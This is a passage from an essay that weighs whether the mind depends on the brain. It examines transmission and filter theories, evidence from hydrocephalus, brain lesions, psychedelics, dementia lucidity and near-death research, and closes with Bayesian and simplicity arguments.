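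This is a good objection to the instrument theory but a weaker one to James's. Even if the brain only transmits the mind, a simple brain could transmit less of it, just as a pipe organ with one key cannot play a fugue however much air it has. F. C. S. Schiller, an Oxford philosopher whom James quotes, held that matter confines consciousness, and that a delicate and complex body lets more of it through than a simple one. Someone who thinks this should expect more intelligent animals to have more complex brains.

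However, the more of a person's abilities a transmission theorist explains by the structure of the brain, the less is left for the source to contribute. In the organ, the tune depends on the keys and pipes, and the air is the same whatever the organist plays. The television is also a poor comparison. A fault in the set can take away the colour or the sound, but it cannot make one character in a drama forget her husband while the rest of the story goes on as written. Brain damage can do something very like this, so the brain must determine much more of a person's mental life than a television determines of a programme.

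### Should damage let more through?

Gennaro and Fishman think the filter theory makes a false prediction. If the brain limits the mind, damaging the brain should remove some of the limits and improve the mind. But damage nearly always makes the mind worse, though a few people gain abilities after an injury.

The objection works against anyone who thinks that the brain mainly holds the mind back. Schiller came close to this view when he suggested that we need to explain forgetting rather than remembering, because the brain enables us to forget. If so, Clive Wearing and Henry Molaison should have remembered more than other people after their brain injuries, but they remembered less. Butler suggested that our bodily senses may be all that keeps us from a higher state of reflection, but people who lose their sight or hearing do not usually reach such a state.

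The objection that brain damage should let more consciousness through does not work against James, who thought that the barrier is lowest when the brain is most active. On his view, an injury that reduces brain activity should let less through, just as a broken organ key silences a note.

J. M. E. McTaggart, another Cambridge philosopher, avoided the objection differently in his 1906 book *Some Dogmas of Religion*. In a passage that Gennaro and Fishman quote, he argued that even if we need a brain to think while we have bodies, we might not need one afterwards, because the need might be "a limitation which was imposed by the presence of the body". In the same way, a diver suffocates under water if her air supply fails, but on land she does not need it. So McTaggart can accept that every brain injury makes thinking worse and still hold that death removes the need for a brain.

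The logic is sound, but we know about the diver because we have seen people breathing on land. McTaggart also doubted that the mind needs the body because, as he argued earlier in *Some Dogmas of Religion*, we have no good reason to believe that matter exists. We are certain only of our sensations, and whatever causes them need not resemble them. He compared matter to the Gorgons and the Harpies, whose existence is possible but not worth taking seriously.

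If McTaggart is right, matter does not produce the mind. But he also insisted that every finding of science would remain true if we gave up the idea of matter, as a truth about which experiences follow which. A surgeon who cuts the corpus callosum will still see the usual effects, and a person who receives enough propofol will still stop responding. The same regularities lead people to expect that experience ends with the brain, whatever brains are made of.

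### The laptop and its battery

In a 2003 passage that Gennaro and Fishman quote, the philosopher Stephen Braude tried to explain how a mind could depend on the brain now and do without it later. He compared the mind to a portable device, such as a laptop, that can run on its battery or on mains power. Having a body is like being plugged in, and existing without one is like running on the battery. Plugged in, the laptop may have a brighter screen, but power surges can also impair or disable it.

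The laptop comparison improves on the television in one way: it allows for real damage to the mind, because a fault in the power supply impairs the laptop itself. Gennaro and Fishman object that we know laptops have batteries, but have no evidence that minds have a second source of power. They add that a laptop has parts, whereas dualists have traditionally held that the soul has none. Braude could answer that he is only showing what is possible, and that a believer in survival need not believe in a soul without parts.

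Braude's example also makes it harder to answer Gennaro and Fishman's question about how the dead would regain lost memories. If a power surge wipes a laptop's files, unplugging the laptop does not bring them back. Recovering them would require another copy, and his example does not include one.

### What the source could keep

Schiller wrote that if a man loses consciousness when his brain is injured, we can explain this equally well by saying that the injury destroyed the mechanism through which consciousness appeared or that it destroyed the seat of consciousness. He thought no evidence for materialism could count against the first explanation, which is the transmission theory's. He even claimed an advantage for the theory when a patient recovers because other parts of the brain take over the work, suggesting that consciousness had turned those parts into a new mechanism. But surviving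 nerve cells can form new connections and take on new work, so recovery does not need help from outside the brain.

Gennaro and Fishman regard this immunity as a fault, and ask what evidence could ever persuade a believer that consciousness dies with the brain. They accuse McTaggart and Braude of treating survival as reasonable to believe merely because it is possible. James, at least, can answer this charge, because he claimed only that dependence on the brain does not rule out immortality. Refuting that claim would require showing that a transmitted consciousness is impossible, which nobody has done. James looked for positive support in religious experience and reports of mediums. If that support is weak, the theory has little in its favour, though brain damage has not refuted it.

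Even if James's theory is true, it is not clear that the person would survive. Augustine quotes the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who pointed out that in James's comparison the living personality corresponds to the coloured light, not to the light in general. If a red window breaks, the sun goes on shining, but the red light on the floor disappears.

So many critics raised a similar objection that James answered it in a preface to the second edition. They said he had left room only for survival in a sort of world soul, with nothing personal about it. James replied that there might be many minds behind the material world, including a larger self for each person. Each experience could leave a trace on that self, as a cheque leaves a stub in the chequebook, and after death these traces would form its memories of life on earth.

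This makes personal survival possible, but it adds a second memory that no doctor has ever observed. That memory would have to record everything Wearing's brain failed to store, without ever helping him recall any of it while he was alive. The transmission theory is therefore consistent with the evidence in the table only if it assumes a source that we cannot observe, and personal survival requires further assumptions about what that source keeps. The dependence thesis explains the same losses without these assumptions. How much this should count against the transmission theory depends partly on how likely someone thought it was beforehand.

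Broad proposed a more modest theory, that a mind might be a compound of a brain and some unknown "psychic factor", just as salt is a compound of two substances, neither of which is salty. This fits all the facts about injury, because a compound changes when either part does. Broad thought it would be foolish to accept such a complicated theory on ordinary facts alone. He considered it only because he thought some mediums had knowledge that nothing simpler could easily explain. But the supposed spirits said strangely little about their present lives, and what they did say struck him as silly. He took this as a sign that no mind was there. At most, he thought, a psychic factor, which is not a mind by itself, had outlasted the body and combined for a while with the medium's brain.

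## Cases of preserved or improved minds despite brain damage

If the brain mainly holds the mind back, as Schiller thought, injuries should occasionally improve it. Bernardo Kastrup, an idealist philosopher, argues that they do. Others who deny that the mind depends on the brain point to people who seem to think well with hardly any brain, or whose minds clear shortly before death. The evidence ranges from solid findings to reports that are little better than anecdotes.

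### Greatly enlarged ventricles

Hydrocephalus is a build-up of fluid in the ventricles, the hollow chambers inside the brain. If it starts early in life, the ventricles can swell until a scan shows a large dark space with a thin rim of brain around it. In the 1970s the British paediatrician John Lorber scanned hundreds of people with the condition and found that some were doing well. The most famous was a student with a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber thought the student's brain tissue was about a millimetre thick, and in 1980 an article in Science described the student as having "virtually no brain".

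It is unclear how many such people Lorber found. Nahm, Rousseau and Greyson (2017), in *Discrepancy Between Cerebral Structure and Cognitive Functioning*, report that fluid filled more than 90 per cent of the skull in 16 of 687 patients, and that half of those 16 had an IQ of 100 or more. Forsdyke (2014), in *Long-term memory*, relies on the Science article and gives 60 out of about 600. Critics often say that Lorber never published his data, but Nahm and colleagues cite an article from 1983 and a paper from 1984 in which he and a colleague estimated brain volumes. Lorber and his colleague put the student's brain at 56 per cent of normal, which is far more than virtually nothing. However, their estimate included parts other than the hemispheres, and the hemispheres had probably shrunk more than those parts.

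Gwern's *Hydrocephalus and Intelligence* summarises further objections by the anthropologist John Hawks. Scanners in the 1970s could not reliably measure a layer one millimetre thick. Since half of all healthy people have an IQ above 100, Lorber's figures also imply that the worst cases did as well as everyone else, and this result more likely reflects how he chose his patients.

Forsdyke, a biochemist, cites two later reports as independent confirmation. The journal retracted one, from Brazil, because its brain images had not come from the researchers' own laboratories (*Retraction*, 2016). The other, *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007), describes a French civil servant, married with two children, whose ventricles were enormous. His case is genuine, but his IQ was 75, which is lower than that of about 95 per cent of people. Forsdyke suggests that such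 people might store their memories outside the body, as computers store files in the cloud, although he says he would bet on storage in the brain.

The Canadian study *Volumetric MRI Analysis of a Case of Severe Ventriculomegaly* (Alders, Minuzzi and colleagues, 2018) reports the kind of measurements that Lorber's cases lack. It describes a 60-year-old man whose ventricles were almost 46 times the normal size and filled half of his skull. He still had 72 per cent as much grey matter and 74 per cent as much white matter as four healthy men of similar age. This is possible because a layer one centimetre thick inside a skull-sized sphere takes up more than a third of the space. The man spoke two languages and played the guitar well, but his IQ was 79, he could not recall a list of words after a brief delay, and he had never lived alone.

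Nahm and colleagues describe a woman with very large ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, who had an IQ of 98, worked as an administrator and spoke seven languages. Neuroskeptic (2015), in *"Is Your Brain Really Necessary?", Revisited*, points out that the grey matter in such scans looks largely intact and in the right place. White matter, which connects brain areas, seems to be missing, but the fluid may have compressed some of it instead of destroying it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed post-mortem study that would settle this.

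Compression also explains the most startling headlines. Mind Matters' *Is Physicalism Dead?* mentions a boy "born with 2% of brain" who now does maths, and adds that his brain later recovered. Lorber followed 54 infants whose brain tissue was at most a centimetre thick, and in 21 of them the brain looked normal after surgeons drained the fluid. One boy, whose tissue was 3 millimetres thick at seven weeks, had an IQ of 135 at the age of ten. A squeezed infant brain can expand and keep growing, so a scan at birth shows little about the brain the child will have later.

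Nahm and colleagues raise a better puzzle about people who have had a whole hemisphere removed. Surgeons have remarked that these patients seem to keep their memories of their own lives, though Nahm and colleagues found no study that tested this directly. Perhaps each hemisphere stores enough of these memories on its own. Nahm and colleagues object that damage to one side can cause severe amnesia, as it did in Lyova Zazetsky, a Soviet soldier with a head wound. But a damaged hemisphere can disrupt a healthy one, which is why removing it helps some people with epilepsy.

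These cases show that some abilities do not need a normal amount of tissue in its usual place, but not that thinking can happen without tissue. James's version of the transmission theory does not predict these cases, since it compares the brain to a pipe organ, and an organ with most of its keys missing should play less music.

### New talents and self-transcendence

In 1996 the neuropsychologist Narinder Kapur reviewed cases in which brain damage improves performance, and called the effect paradoxical functional facilitation. In an experiment that James Sprague published in 1966, cats that had lost the visual cortex on one side of the brain ignored everything in the opposite half of their view. They began to respond to it again after Sprague damaged part of the midbrain on the side opposite the first lesion. The usual explanation is that brain areas inhibit one another, so a second lesion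 can undo part of the harm from the first.

Bruce Miller and his colleagues found a more dramatic gain in people with frontotemporal dementia, which damages the front and sides of the brain. In 1998 they reported that five of the 69 patients they interviewed had become visual artists in the early stages of the disease. In four of the five, the damage was mainly in the front of the temporal lobes and spared the outer frontal cortex. Their visual skills survived while their language and social skills declined severely.

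Miller's group suggested that the failing temporal lobes had stopped inhibiting visual areas further back in the brain. The patients may also have practised obsessively, because people with this dementia often repeat one activity for hours. Both explanations depend on brain tissue the patients still had. Anyone who thinks the brain filters a richer mind would have to explain why more of it came through as painting while speech was disappearing.

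Kastrup also cites a 2010 study by Cosimo Urgesi and his colleagues, who gave personality questionnaires to 88 people before and after surgery for brain tumours. Scores for self-transcendence rose after damage to the lower parietal cortex on either side. The scale measures things such as losing oneself in an activity, feeling at one with nature and accepting what science cannot explain. The study is well designed because the researchers tested the same people twice and mapped the damage. But a higher score does not mean more consciousness. The parietal cortex helps people track the boundary between their body and the world, so damage there might well weaken the sense of being a separate self. The result is good evidence that even spiritual feelings depend on the brain.

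### Psychedelics and reduced brain activity

Kastrup's best-known example involves no brain damage. In 2012 Robin Carhart-Harris and his colleagues injected 30 volunteers with psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and scanned their brains. Blood flow and the related scanner signal fell, with no increase in any region, and the decreases were larger in people who reported stronger effects. Kastrup took this to mean that less brain activity had produced a richer experience, as a filter theory would predict.

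Carhart-Harris now reads the result differently. In *The entropic brain today* (2026), he says psilocybin may narrow blood vessels and briefly break the usual link between blood flow and the firing of nerve cells. He now describes the drug's main effect as "excitatory dysregulation", especially in the cortex. *Psilocybin-induced changes in cerebral blood flow* (Rieser, Gubser and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the fall in total blood flow in 70 people, but also notes that earlier studies had found increases in the brain's sugar use, mainly in frontal areas. *Dose-dependent changes in global brain activity and functional connectivity* reports the opposite mismatch in anaesthetised rats. A related drug increased their blood flow response to a touch on the whiskers while nerve activity fell.

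Measures of the pattern of brain activity give a more consistent result. *Psilocybin desynchronizes the human brain* reports that a high dose disrupted coordination between brain areas more than three times as much as the stimulant methylphenidate did, and that people with larger disruptions had stronger experiences. Carhart-Harris also cites recordings in which psilocybin, LSD and ketamine made the brain's signals harder to compress. Anaesthetics and deep sleep make them easier to compress.

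Kastrup and the psychologist Edward Kelly have replied that these increases are tiny compared with the change in experience. That is a fair objection to the claim that compressibility explains psychedelic visions. But nobody knows how large a change in the signal a vivid vision requires, and a change in the pattern of activity is still a change in what the brain is doing. Carhart-Harris is not a physicalist in the usual sense. He leans towards the view that mind and brain are two aspects of one thing.

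### Clarity in severe dementia

The biologist Michael Nahm coined the term "terminal lucidity" in 2009 for a sudden return of clear thought shortly before death. He and his colleagues later collected 83 reports from the previous 250 years. Most came from relatives, nurses or doctors writing from memory, and people are more likely to write about a remarkable death than an ordinary one.

In 2019 George Mashour and colleagues proposed the broader term "paradoxical lucidity" for meaningful communication by a patient who seemed to have permanently lost the capacity for it. They argued that such episodes, if confirmed, would mean that severe dementia is partly a reversible failure of brain networks.

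For *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity*, Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025) asked the carers of 151 people with moderate or severe dementia to log moments of mental clarity as they occurred. Carers of 93 patients (62 per cent) recorded at least one, and 267 in all. About a third of these events involved old memories and about a quarter were non-verbal. Carers linked some to music, anniversaries or changes in medication.

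This is much better evidence than recollections, but "lucidity" here covers everything from a meaningful look to a recovered memory. Only 151 of 1,405 eligible patients joined, and carers who had already seen such moments may have been keener to take part. Nobody recorded the patients' brain activity during an episode. Gallardo, Rudnisky and Coni (2026), in *Lucidity*, still describe the research as in its infancy.

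Suppose, though, that a woman who has not spoken for a year really does greet her son by name and ask about his children. On the dependence thesis, her brain must have kept those memories, but something stopped her from using them. On the instrument theory, her mind had them all along. Because speaking takes a working brain, both sides must suppose that her brain suddenly worked better. That improvement would explain her speech without an intact mind elsewhere. Such episodes count strongly against the assumption that any ability a patient with dementia seems to have lost is gone for good.

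### Near-death experiences

Some people who come close to death later describe leaving their body, watching doctors treat them, meeting dead relatives or reviewing their lives. If these experiences happened while the brain was inactive, they would contradict the dependence thesis directly. But it is hard to tell when they happened. The memories might have formed in the seconds before the brain failed, while chest compressions were supplying it with blood, or during the slow recovery afterwards.

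AWARE II, a study that Sam Parnia and his colleagues published in 2023, investigated whether people can be conscious during cardiac arrest. When a patient's heart stopped in one of 25 hospitals, a researcher rushed to the bedside with a tablet that showed images and headphones that played the names of three fruits. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 were well enough to be interviewed. Eleven had memories or perceptions suggesting consciousness, and six of these described a typical near-death experience. None identified the images, and one named the fruits.

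The team also recorded EEG during resuscitation. Some patients showed rhythms compatible with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes after it began, although their brains were short of oxygen. The researchers could not match any of these recordings to a survivor's memory, but the recordings weaken the assumption that the brain is inactive the whole time the heart is stopped.

Also in 2023, Gang Xu, Jimo Borjigin and their colleagues published recordings from four comatose patients who died after doctors withdrew their ventilators. In two of them, fast gamma activity surged as oxygen ran out, partly in an area at the back of the cortex that some researchers associate with conscious experience. Both patients had a history of seizures, and muscle activity can contaminate gamma recordings. Neither patient survived to report whether they had experienced anything. The study shows that a dying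 brain can be surprisingly active, but it is weak evidence about what near-death experiences are.

Later models combine several causes. *Near‐Death Experience During Emergency Ketamine Use* describes one, NEPTUNE, that includes low oxygen, high carbon dioxide, chemical changes in the brain and some people's tendency to feel detached from themselves. One study found higher carbon dioxide in cardiac arrest survivors who reported near-death experiences, and ketamine produces similar experiences in people who are not dying. *The gamma-band activity model of the near-death experience*, a critique of explanations based on surges like those Xu recorded, accepts that the experiences are real but treats their nature as unresolved. Identifying plausible causes does not prove that they produced any particular person's experience, but anyone arguing that consciousness survives death needs a case that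 none of these causes could have produced.

A case might qualify if the patient reports something that really happened in the room. In the best case from Parnia's earlier study, published in 2014, a man accurately described people and sounds from about three minutes of his own resuscitation. His room had none of the hidden pictures that the team had put up as a test, and he may have heard much of what he described.

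### *The Immortal Mind*

Egnor and O'Leary use most of these findings in their book. In *A Science-Based Case for the Immortality of the Human Soul*, an article for the Christian bioethics centre CBHD, O'Leary counts perception, memory and emotion among the brain's material powers. She argues that only abstract thought and moral choice are immaterial and outlive the body.

Two of Egnor and O'Leary's main examples do not fit this division. They assign memory and sight to the brain, so neither should work without it. Yet a dementia patient who becomes lucid regains her memory, and a patient who watches his own resuscitation is seeing. O'Leary also misreports a study by Alexander Batthyány and Bruce Greyson, saying that more than 80 per cent of 124 people with dementia became lucid at some point. Batthyány and Greyson collected only cases in which a lucid episode had occurred, and the figure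 is the share of those episodes in which observers described a complete recovery.

The claim about abstract thought is easier to test. In a 2011 blog post, Egnor argued that the higher a mental function is, the less closely it corresponds to brain anatomy. He wrote that he had passed at least 3,000 catheters through patients' brains without seeing a change in their mental state, and that most strokes are silent. The neurologist Steven Novella replied that surgeons usually choose a route through the right frontal lobe because damage there does the least harm. A large Dutch study published in 2003 found that older people who had silent strokes were more than twice as likely to develop dementia.

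Brain damage can also remove abstract abilities selectively. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti, Brian Butterworth and Gianfranco Denes described an Italian woman who had kept a hotel's accounts until she had a stroke in the left side of her brain. Afterwards she could still talk and reason about other things but could not cope with numbers above four. Elizabeth Warrington's patient D.R.C., a doctor, understood what addition was but no longer knew the answers to simple sums, and might say that five plus seven was roughly 13.

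Brain damage can also impair reasoning. In 1999 James Waltz and his colleagues gave people with prefrontal damage problems such as working out who is tallest from two statements, each comparing a pair of people. These patients did very badly whenever they had to combine the two statements. Patients with temporal damage and a similar overall IQ did not have this difficulty, although they did worse on tests of memory and general knowledge. This is nearly the opposite of what Egnor and O'Leary should expect. Memory Key's *Intelligence & the brain* describes a study of 241 people with brain lesions in which general intelligence depended on a network of frontal and parietal areas and the fibres that connect them.

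Egnor is right that no single spot in the brain does long division. But an ability that depends on a network will survive many small injuries and fail after others. A commenter on his post compared this to covering half of a lens, which leaves the whole image visible but slightly dimmer.

A follower of Aquinas can answer, as Feser does, that even an immaterial intellect needs the brain's help. This is consistent with everything Waltz and Warrington found, but anyone who accepts it must give up Egnor's claim that brain damage spares abstract thought, and with it the reason for citing neurosurgery as evidence.

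### What a decisive case would look like

| Finding | What it counts against | What would count against dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged ventricles | The idea that normal thought needs a normal-looking brain | A post-mortem showing too few nerve cells to support the person's abilities |
| Gains after lesions | The idea that every area only adds abilities | A gain that no remaining tissue could produce |
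| Lucidity in dementia | The idea that lost abilities are always destroyed | Fluent speech from a patient whose language areas were dead |
| Psychedelic experience | The idea that richer experience needs more blood flow | Vivid experience during near-silence throughout the brain |
| Near-death experience | The idea that a stopped heart means an inactive brain | Knowledge gained while the brain was shown to be inactive |

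The last row offers the clearest test. A patient would have to report something she could not have learned or guessed before or after her cardiac arrest, such as a random picture that nobody in the room had seen. Recordings would have to show that her whole brain, not just the cortex beneath the electrodes, was inactive while the picture was displayed. Other hospitals would then have to repeat the result. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale* is an attempt to grade how well such reports meet these standards.

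Even if a survivor described the picture correctly, she would be using her brain to do so, and we would still have to explain how the memory got there. But such a result would be very hard to reconcile with the dependence thesis. AWARE II came close to the right design, but its null result is weak evidence because so few people could have passed the test. The study covered 567 cardiac arrests and found only six survivors with a typical near-death experience. At that rate, researchers would have to reach about 9,500 arrests to interview a hundred such survivors.

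## What the evidence can and cannot decide about mind and brain

Nobody has yet documented a mind that went on working without a working brain. Physicalists, dualists and idealists all accept that people who lose their visual cortex go blind, so accepting this does not make anyone a physicalist. In *The metaphysical neutrality of cognitive science*, Chen and Yoshimi (2023) argue that the same is true of nearly everything scientists have learned about the brain and experience. They disagree with the biologist E. O. Wilson, whom they quote as writing that scientists had probed the brain so thoroughly that no place remained where a nonphysical mind could reside.

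### A rule that all sides can accept

Chen and Yoshimi begin by observing that the brain can change while experience, as far as anyone can tell, stays the same. When an experimenter makes a sound gradually louder, the listener's nerve cells behave differently, but she notices nothing until the change passes a threshold. When Wilder Penfield stimulated his patients' cortex, he got no response until the current reached a certain strength. Chen and Yoshimi know of no law by which experience changes while the brain stays the same. Someone who follows Block might suspect that the listener's experience was changing all along without her noticing, but that would only make the match between brain and experience closer.

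The simplest rule that would produce this pattern is supervenience, on which everything physical about a person fixes everything mental. Let P(x) stand for the complete state of person x's brain at a given moment, and M(x) for the complete state of x's consciousness. Full determination is then the claim that:

For all x and y, if P(x) = P(y), then M(x) = M(y).

Put another way, there is a function f such that M(x) = f(P(x)), where P(x) is the brain state and M(x) the conscious state. Different brain states can go with the same conscious state, including no experience at all, so very different injuries can all eliminate experience. The rule also restricts timing. If a woman's experience changes at noon, her brain must also change at noon, to a state that goes with the new experience.

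Probabilistic determination is looser:

M(x) is a random draw from g(P(x)).

Here g assigns each brain state probabilities that cluster around one conscious state. Two people with identical brains would then probably have similar, though perhaps not identical, experiences. Chen and Yoshimi imagine a driver who is listening to the radio, looking at mountains and thinking about a meeting. Her brain state determines nearly all of this, but she may decide to turn the dial an instant before the decision registers in her brain.

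Each position on mind and brain is consistent with both rules, but leads us to expect one more than the other. Physicalists and idealists think that mind and brain are one system described in two ways, so the two should change together, as full determination requires. Substance dualists think that mind and brain are two different things that communicate, and communication tends to be imperfect. A signal may pick up noise, or a mind that chooses freely may change slightly before its brain does. Dualists should therefore expect probabilistic determination, unless something such as a harmony arranged by God keeps mind and brain exactly matched.

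Data could therefore slightly favour one side. Suppose people in a silent room are asked whether they hear a tone, and occasionally someone says yes although their auditory cortex is quiet. Under full determination, every such mismatch must be a measurement error, such as a slip or a bored guess, while under probabilistic determination there should be some mismatches beyond those errors. If other tests show that people make such errors in 2 per cent of trials, 20 mismatches in 1,000 trials need no further explanation, but 60 would need one.

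Chen and Yoshimi admit that such an experiment would be hard to carry out because of the many sources of noise. It also has a problem in principle, because a quiet auditory cortex does not show that the whole brain was in the same state each time. No scanner records a complete brain state, so a physicalist could attribute the 40 extra reports to differences that the scanner missed.

The rules exclude some views. Suppose two men with different pasts have damaged brains that are now exactly alike, and neither can remember his past. On the instrument theory, each man's mind still holds his own memories, so identical brains go with very different minds, which breaks both rules. But neither rule covers minds without bodies. Chen and Yoshimi point out that a dualist can accept full determination for the living and still believe that a mind continues after its body is gone.

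### One stroke, five explanations

A woman might have a stroke that destroys the colour areas on both sides of her brain and, like the painter Jonathan I., lose colour from her sight, imagination and dreams. She would say everything looks grey. A physicalist would think that her experience of colour was activity in her brain, and that the stroke ended it.

A property dualist thinks that the activity and the experience were different things joined by a law of nature, so when the activity stopped, her experience of colour stopped too. Some property dualists believe that a creature physically identical to her but with no experience is conceivable. They can still accept full determination if they treat it as a law of our world rather than a truth about every possible world.

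Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes experience but experience causes nothing. On this view, the stroke changed both the woman's experience and her speech, but losing the experience of colour did not make her say "grey". Her report can still be evidence of her experience, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm without causing it, because low pressure causes both. This holds only if the brain reliably causes experiences that match what people report. We can check barometers against storms, but nobody can check the woman's reports against her experience without relying on another report.

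William Hasker, a philosopher of religion, holds a view he calls emergent dualism. According to the television series Closer to Truth, he thinks a unified experience cannot be spread across the many parts of a brain, so whatever has the experience must be a single thing without parts. He thinks the brain generates this thing, much as a magnet generates a magnetic field, rather than God creating it separately. It then acts back on the brain. If the stroke damages the brain that generates the mind, it is no surprise that the mind lacks colour. Dilley (2003), in *Critique of Emergent Dualism*, notes that Hasker recognises a limit to the comparison, because the properties of a magnetic field are not new in the strong sense that he claims for the mind.

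Hasker and Keith Augustine argue about this view in The Brains Blog's *Dualism and the Afterlife*. Augustine thinks that two distinct things with their own ways of working should be largely independent, so the drug PCP should not impair a person's moral judgement, but it does. Hasker answers that this is only a hunch about how closely two things can interact. He points out that a glitch in a computer program can spoil a mathematician's results even though she is distinct from the computer. He adds that he devised the view in 1974 without such evidence in mind, and that Karl Popper and Peter Unger held similar views although neither believed in an afterlife.

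Hasker is right that his theory, emergent dualism, was not a last-minute repair, but it does little to support the mind's survival after death. In 1983 he asked of a mind that the brain generates, "how can it fail to perish with the brain?" He answers that God might supply a replacement brain or sustain the mind in some other way. He also concedes that the neurological evidence puts pressure even on emergent dualism.

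An idealist has to explain the stroke without assuming that brains exist outside experience. Chen and Yoshimi describe one way to do this. A neurologist has the experience of seeing a dark patch on a scan and of hearing her patient say that the world is grey. She has found that these two kinds of experience go together, so she expects the next patient with the same patch to say the same thing. Other idealists think that reality consists of countless tiny subjects, each with simple experiences of its own, and that a brain is an arrangement of them. On this view, the stroke changes the arrangement, and the woman's experience changes with it.

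All five views predict the same scans and the same answers from the patient. Jones and LaRock (2021), in *From Murphy's Christian Physicalism to Lowe's Dualism*, argue that neuroscientists can find which brain activity goes with an experience but cannot tell whether the two are identical, whether one causes the other, or whether they are related in some other way. They are defending a form of dualism, but a physicalist can accept this point.

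### The argument in numbers

When several hypotheses are consistent with the evidence, we can compare how strongly each one led us to expect it. Using Bayes' rule, we multiply the probability we gave each hypothesis beforehand by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then scale the results to add up to 100 per cent. Gennaro and Fishman argue in these terms that the destruction of the mind along with the brain is highly probable if the mind depends on the brain, and highly improbable if it does not.

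Nobody has observed the destruction of a whole mind from the inside, and whether it happens is the question in dispute. People have observed that damage to particular parts of the brain removes particular abilities, and that the patients themselves notice that they cannot remember or imagine certain things. The table uses these observations as evidence to compare three hypotheses: that the brain produces or constitutes the mind, that the mind works independently and uses the brain only for input and output, and James's idea that the brain transmits a consciousness it does not make. The percentages in the table are invented for illustration.

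| | Brain produces mind | Mind works independently | Brain transmits mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability beforehand | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Probability of selective losses if true | 90% | 2% | 80% |
| The two multiplied | 0.36 | 0.008 | 0.16 |
| Probability afterwards | 68% | 2% | 30% |

We started by giving equal probability to the view that the brain produces the mind and the view that the mind is independent of the brain. The evidence makes the second view 45 times less probable than the first. We put the chance of seeing the losses if the mind were independent at 2 per cent, which allows for patients who are mistaken about their own minds, as people with anosognosia are. Even if we raise that figure to 20 per cent, the probability that the mind is independent is only 13 per cent.

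The strokes barely change the relative probability of production and transmission. Production was twice as probable as transmission beforehand and is 2.25 times as probable afterwards. Someone who began with 10 per cent for production, 40 for independence and 50 for transmission would end with 18, 2 and 80. The two readers agree about the strokes but still disagree about what the brain does, because they began with different probabilities.

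All the selective losses together count as roughly one piece of evidence, which favours production over transmission by a factor of only 1.125. Once a transmission theorist has learned that the brain shapes experience in detail, she expects similar losses in the next patient. Repeating the calculation for twenty patients would wrongly raise the factor to more than ten.

Augustine and Yonatan Fishman make a related argument in a chapter that The Secular Frontier's *The Myth of an Afterlife Chapter 10* (2022) quotes at length. They borrow an example from John Stuart Mill, that we can't remove the moon to test its effect on the tides, but we can see that the tide rises higher when the moon is closer. They apply the tests that epidemiologists use to judge whether a correlation is causal. The link between brain and mind is strong and consistent, the injury comes before the loss, and the losses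 can be very specific. Damage to one junction in the left hemisphere, for example, takes away the names of tools but spares other names. These tests are good evidence that the brain affects the mind. But they don't show that the brain produces consciousness, because the link would pass the same tests if the brain only transmitted it, just as the moon affects the sea without producing it.

### What added assumptions cost

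The parapsychologist John Palmer rejects the 2 per cent figure, saying that dualists "'predict' such relationships every bit as much as materialists do". Augustine replies that anyone can make a hypothesis fit the facts by adding untestable assumptions, such as that the mind can do nothing without the brain while it has a body.

Adding such an assumption improves the dualist theory's fit with the evidence, but it also makes the theory much narrower and so less likely to be true to begin with. Suppose that only one in twenty versions of the independent mind includes the assumption. In the calculation, that version starts with a probability of 2 per cent instead of 40. Even if it predicts the losses exactly as well as production does, it ends up twenty times less probable than production.

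The table may favour transmission too much for the same reason. Its 80 per cent applies to a version of the theory that already allows for detailed losses. Schiller's idea that the brain mainly holds the mind back would have led us to expect gains after brain injury. If only a quarter of the theories that place the source of consciousness outside the brain predict detailed losses, and the others predict almost none, the average falls to about 20 per cent. The final probability is then 10 per cent for transmission and 88 per cent for production.

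Production is also compatible with a brain that produces the mind as a single whole, so that damage anywhere would dim everything a little. That would fit the dependence thesis equally well. A physicalist who knew nothing about strokes therefore could not have been 90 per cent sure of selective losses, and production's lead over transmission would shrink again. The size of that lead depends on how many versions of each theory people think worth considering, and there is no agreed way to count them.

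### How much simplicity can carry

In *Sensations and Brain Processes*, Smart (1959) says he resists dualism mainly because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should not assume more kinds of thing than we need. He points out that a correlation requires two things, so a detective can correlate footprints with a burglar, but not Bill Sikes the burglar with Bill Sikes. Smart would rather say that a sensation is a brain process, just as lightning is an electrical discharge and not something that accompanies one.

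He also distrusts the laws that dualists need. He expects the basic laws of nature to relate simple things, such as particles. A law linking an experience to an arrangement of billions of nerve cells would be unlike any other, and Smart says such laws have "a queer 'smell'". He admits this part of his case is "largely a confession of faith".

Simplicity is a reason to doubt every view that says something exists besides the brain, but not idealism, which also has only one basic kind of thing. Chen and Yoshimi doubt that considerations like simplicity can be used to choose between theories that fit the data equally well.

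Lycan accepts that simplicity is a reason to believe a theory but calls it "a very posterior reason", one that counts only when nearly everything else is equal. He thinks dualists believe in the mind because they know their own pains from the inside, and those pains do not seem physical. Materialists, in his view, wrongly treat the mind as something postulated to explain behaviour, like a new particle, and then complain that it isn't needed. He thinks the philosopher David Papineau's version of the causal argument for physicalism also relies too heavily on simplicity. It assumes that effects do not regularly have two full sets of causes, and Lycan says only simplicity rules out the possibility that a pain and a brain event are each a full cause of someone's cry.

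Physicalists answer that one thing can seem like two when we know it in two ways. Smart remarks that a peasant who has never heard of neurons can still describe his aches, just as he can talk about lightning without knowing about electricity. So we should expect pain not to seem like brain activity even if it is. This greatly weakens the dualist's evidence from introspection. But it shows only that pain could be brain activity, and physicalists still have to appeal to simplicity to argue that it is.

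Lycan's defence of dualism does not help the transmission theory as much. A woman may know from the inside that she is in pain, but not that her pain has a source beyond her brain. That source is a postulate, unless mystics' reports count as observations of it, and simplicity is a fair objection to it. The objection belongs in the first row of the table. Before considering the strokes, a reader who thinks an unobserved source very unlikely may judge production ten times as probable as transmission, and the strokes will leave that ratio almost unchanged.

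Hasker thinks that religious belief should count too, since someone with good reasons to believe in God has more reason to expect an afterlife. Augustine objects that nobody should let Scientology influence how they judge a theory in psychiatry. Hasker is right that everyone starts from some view of the world. But belief in God can raise the probability of survival only as much as the reasons for that belief justify, and it does not make brain damage better evidence for an independent mind.

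### Predictions that could separate the theories

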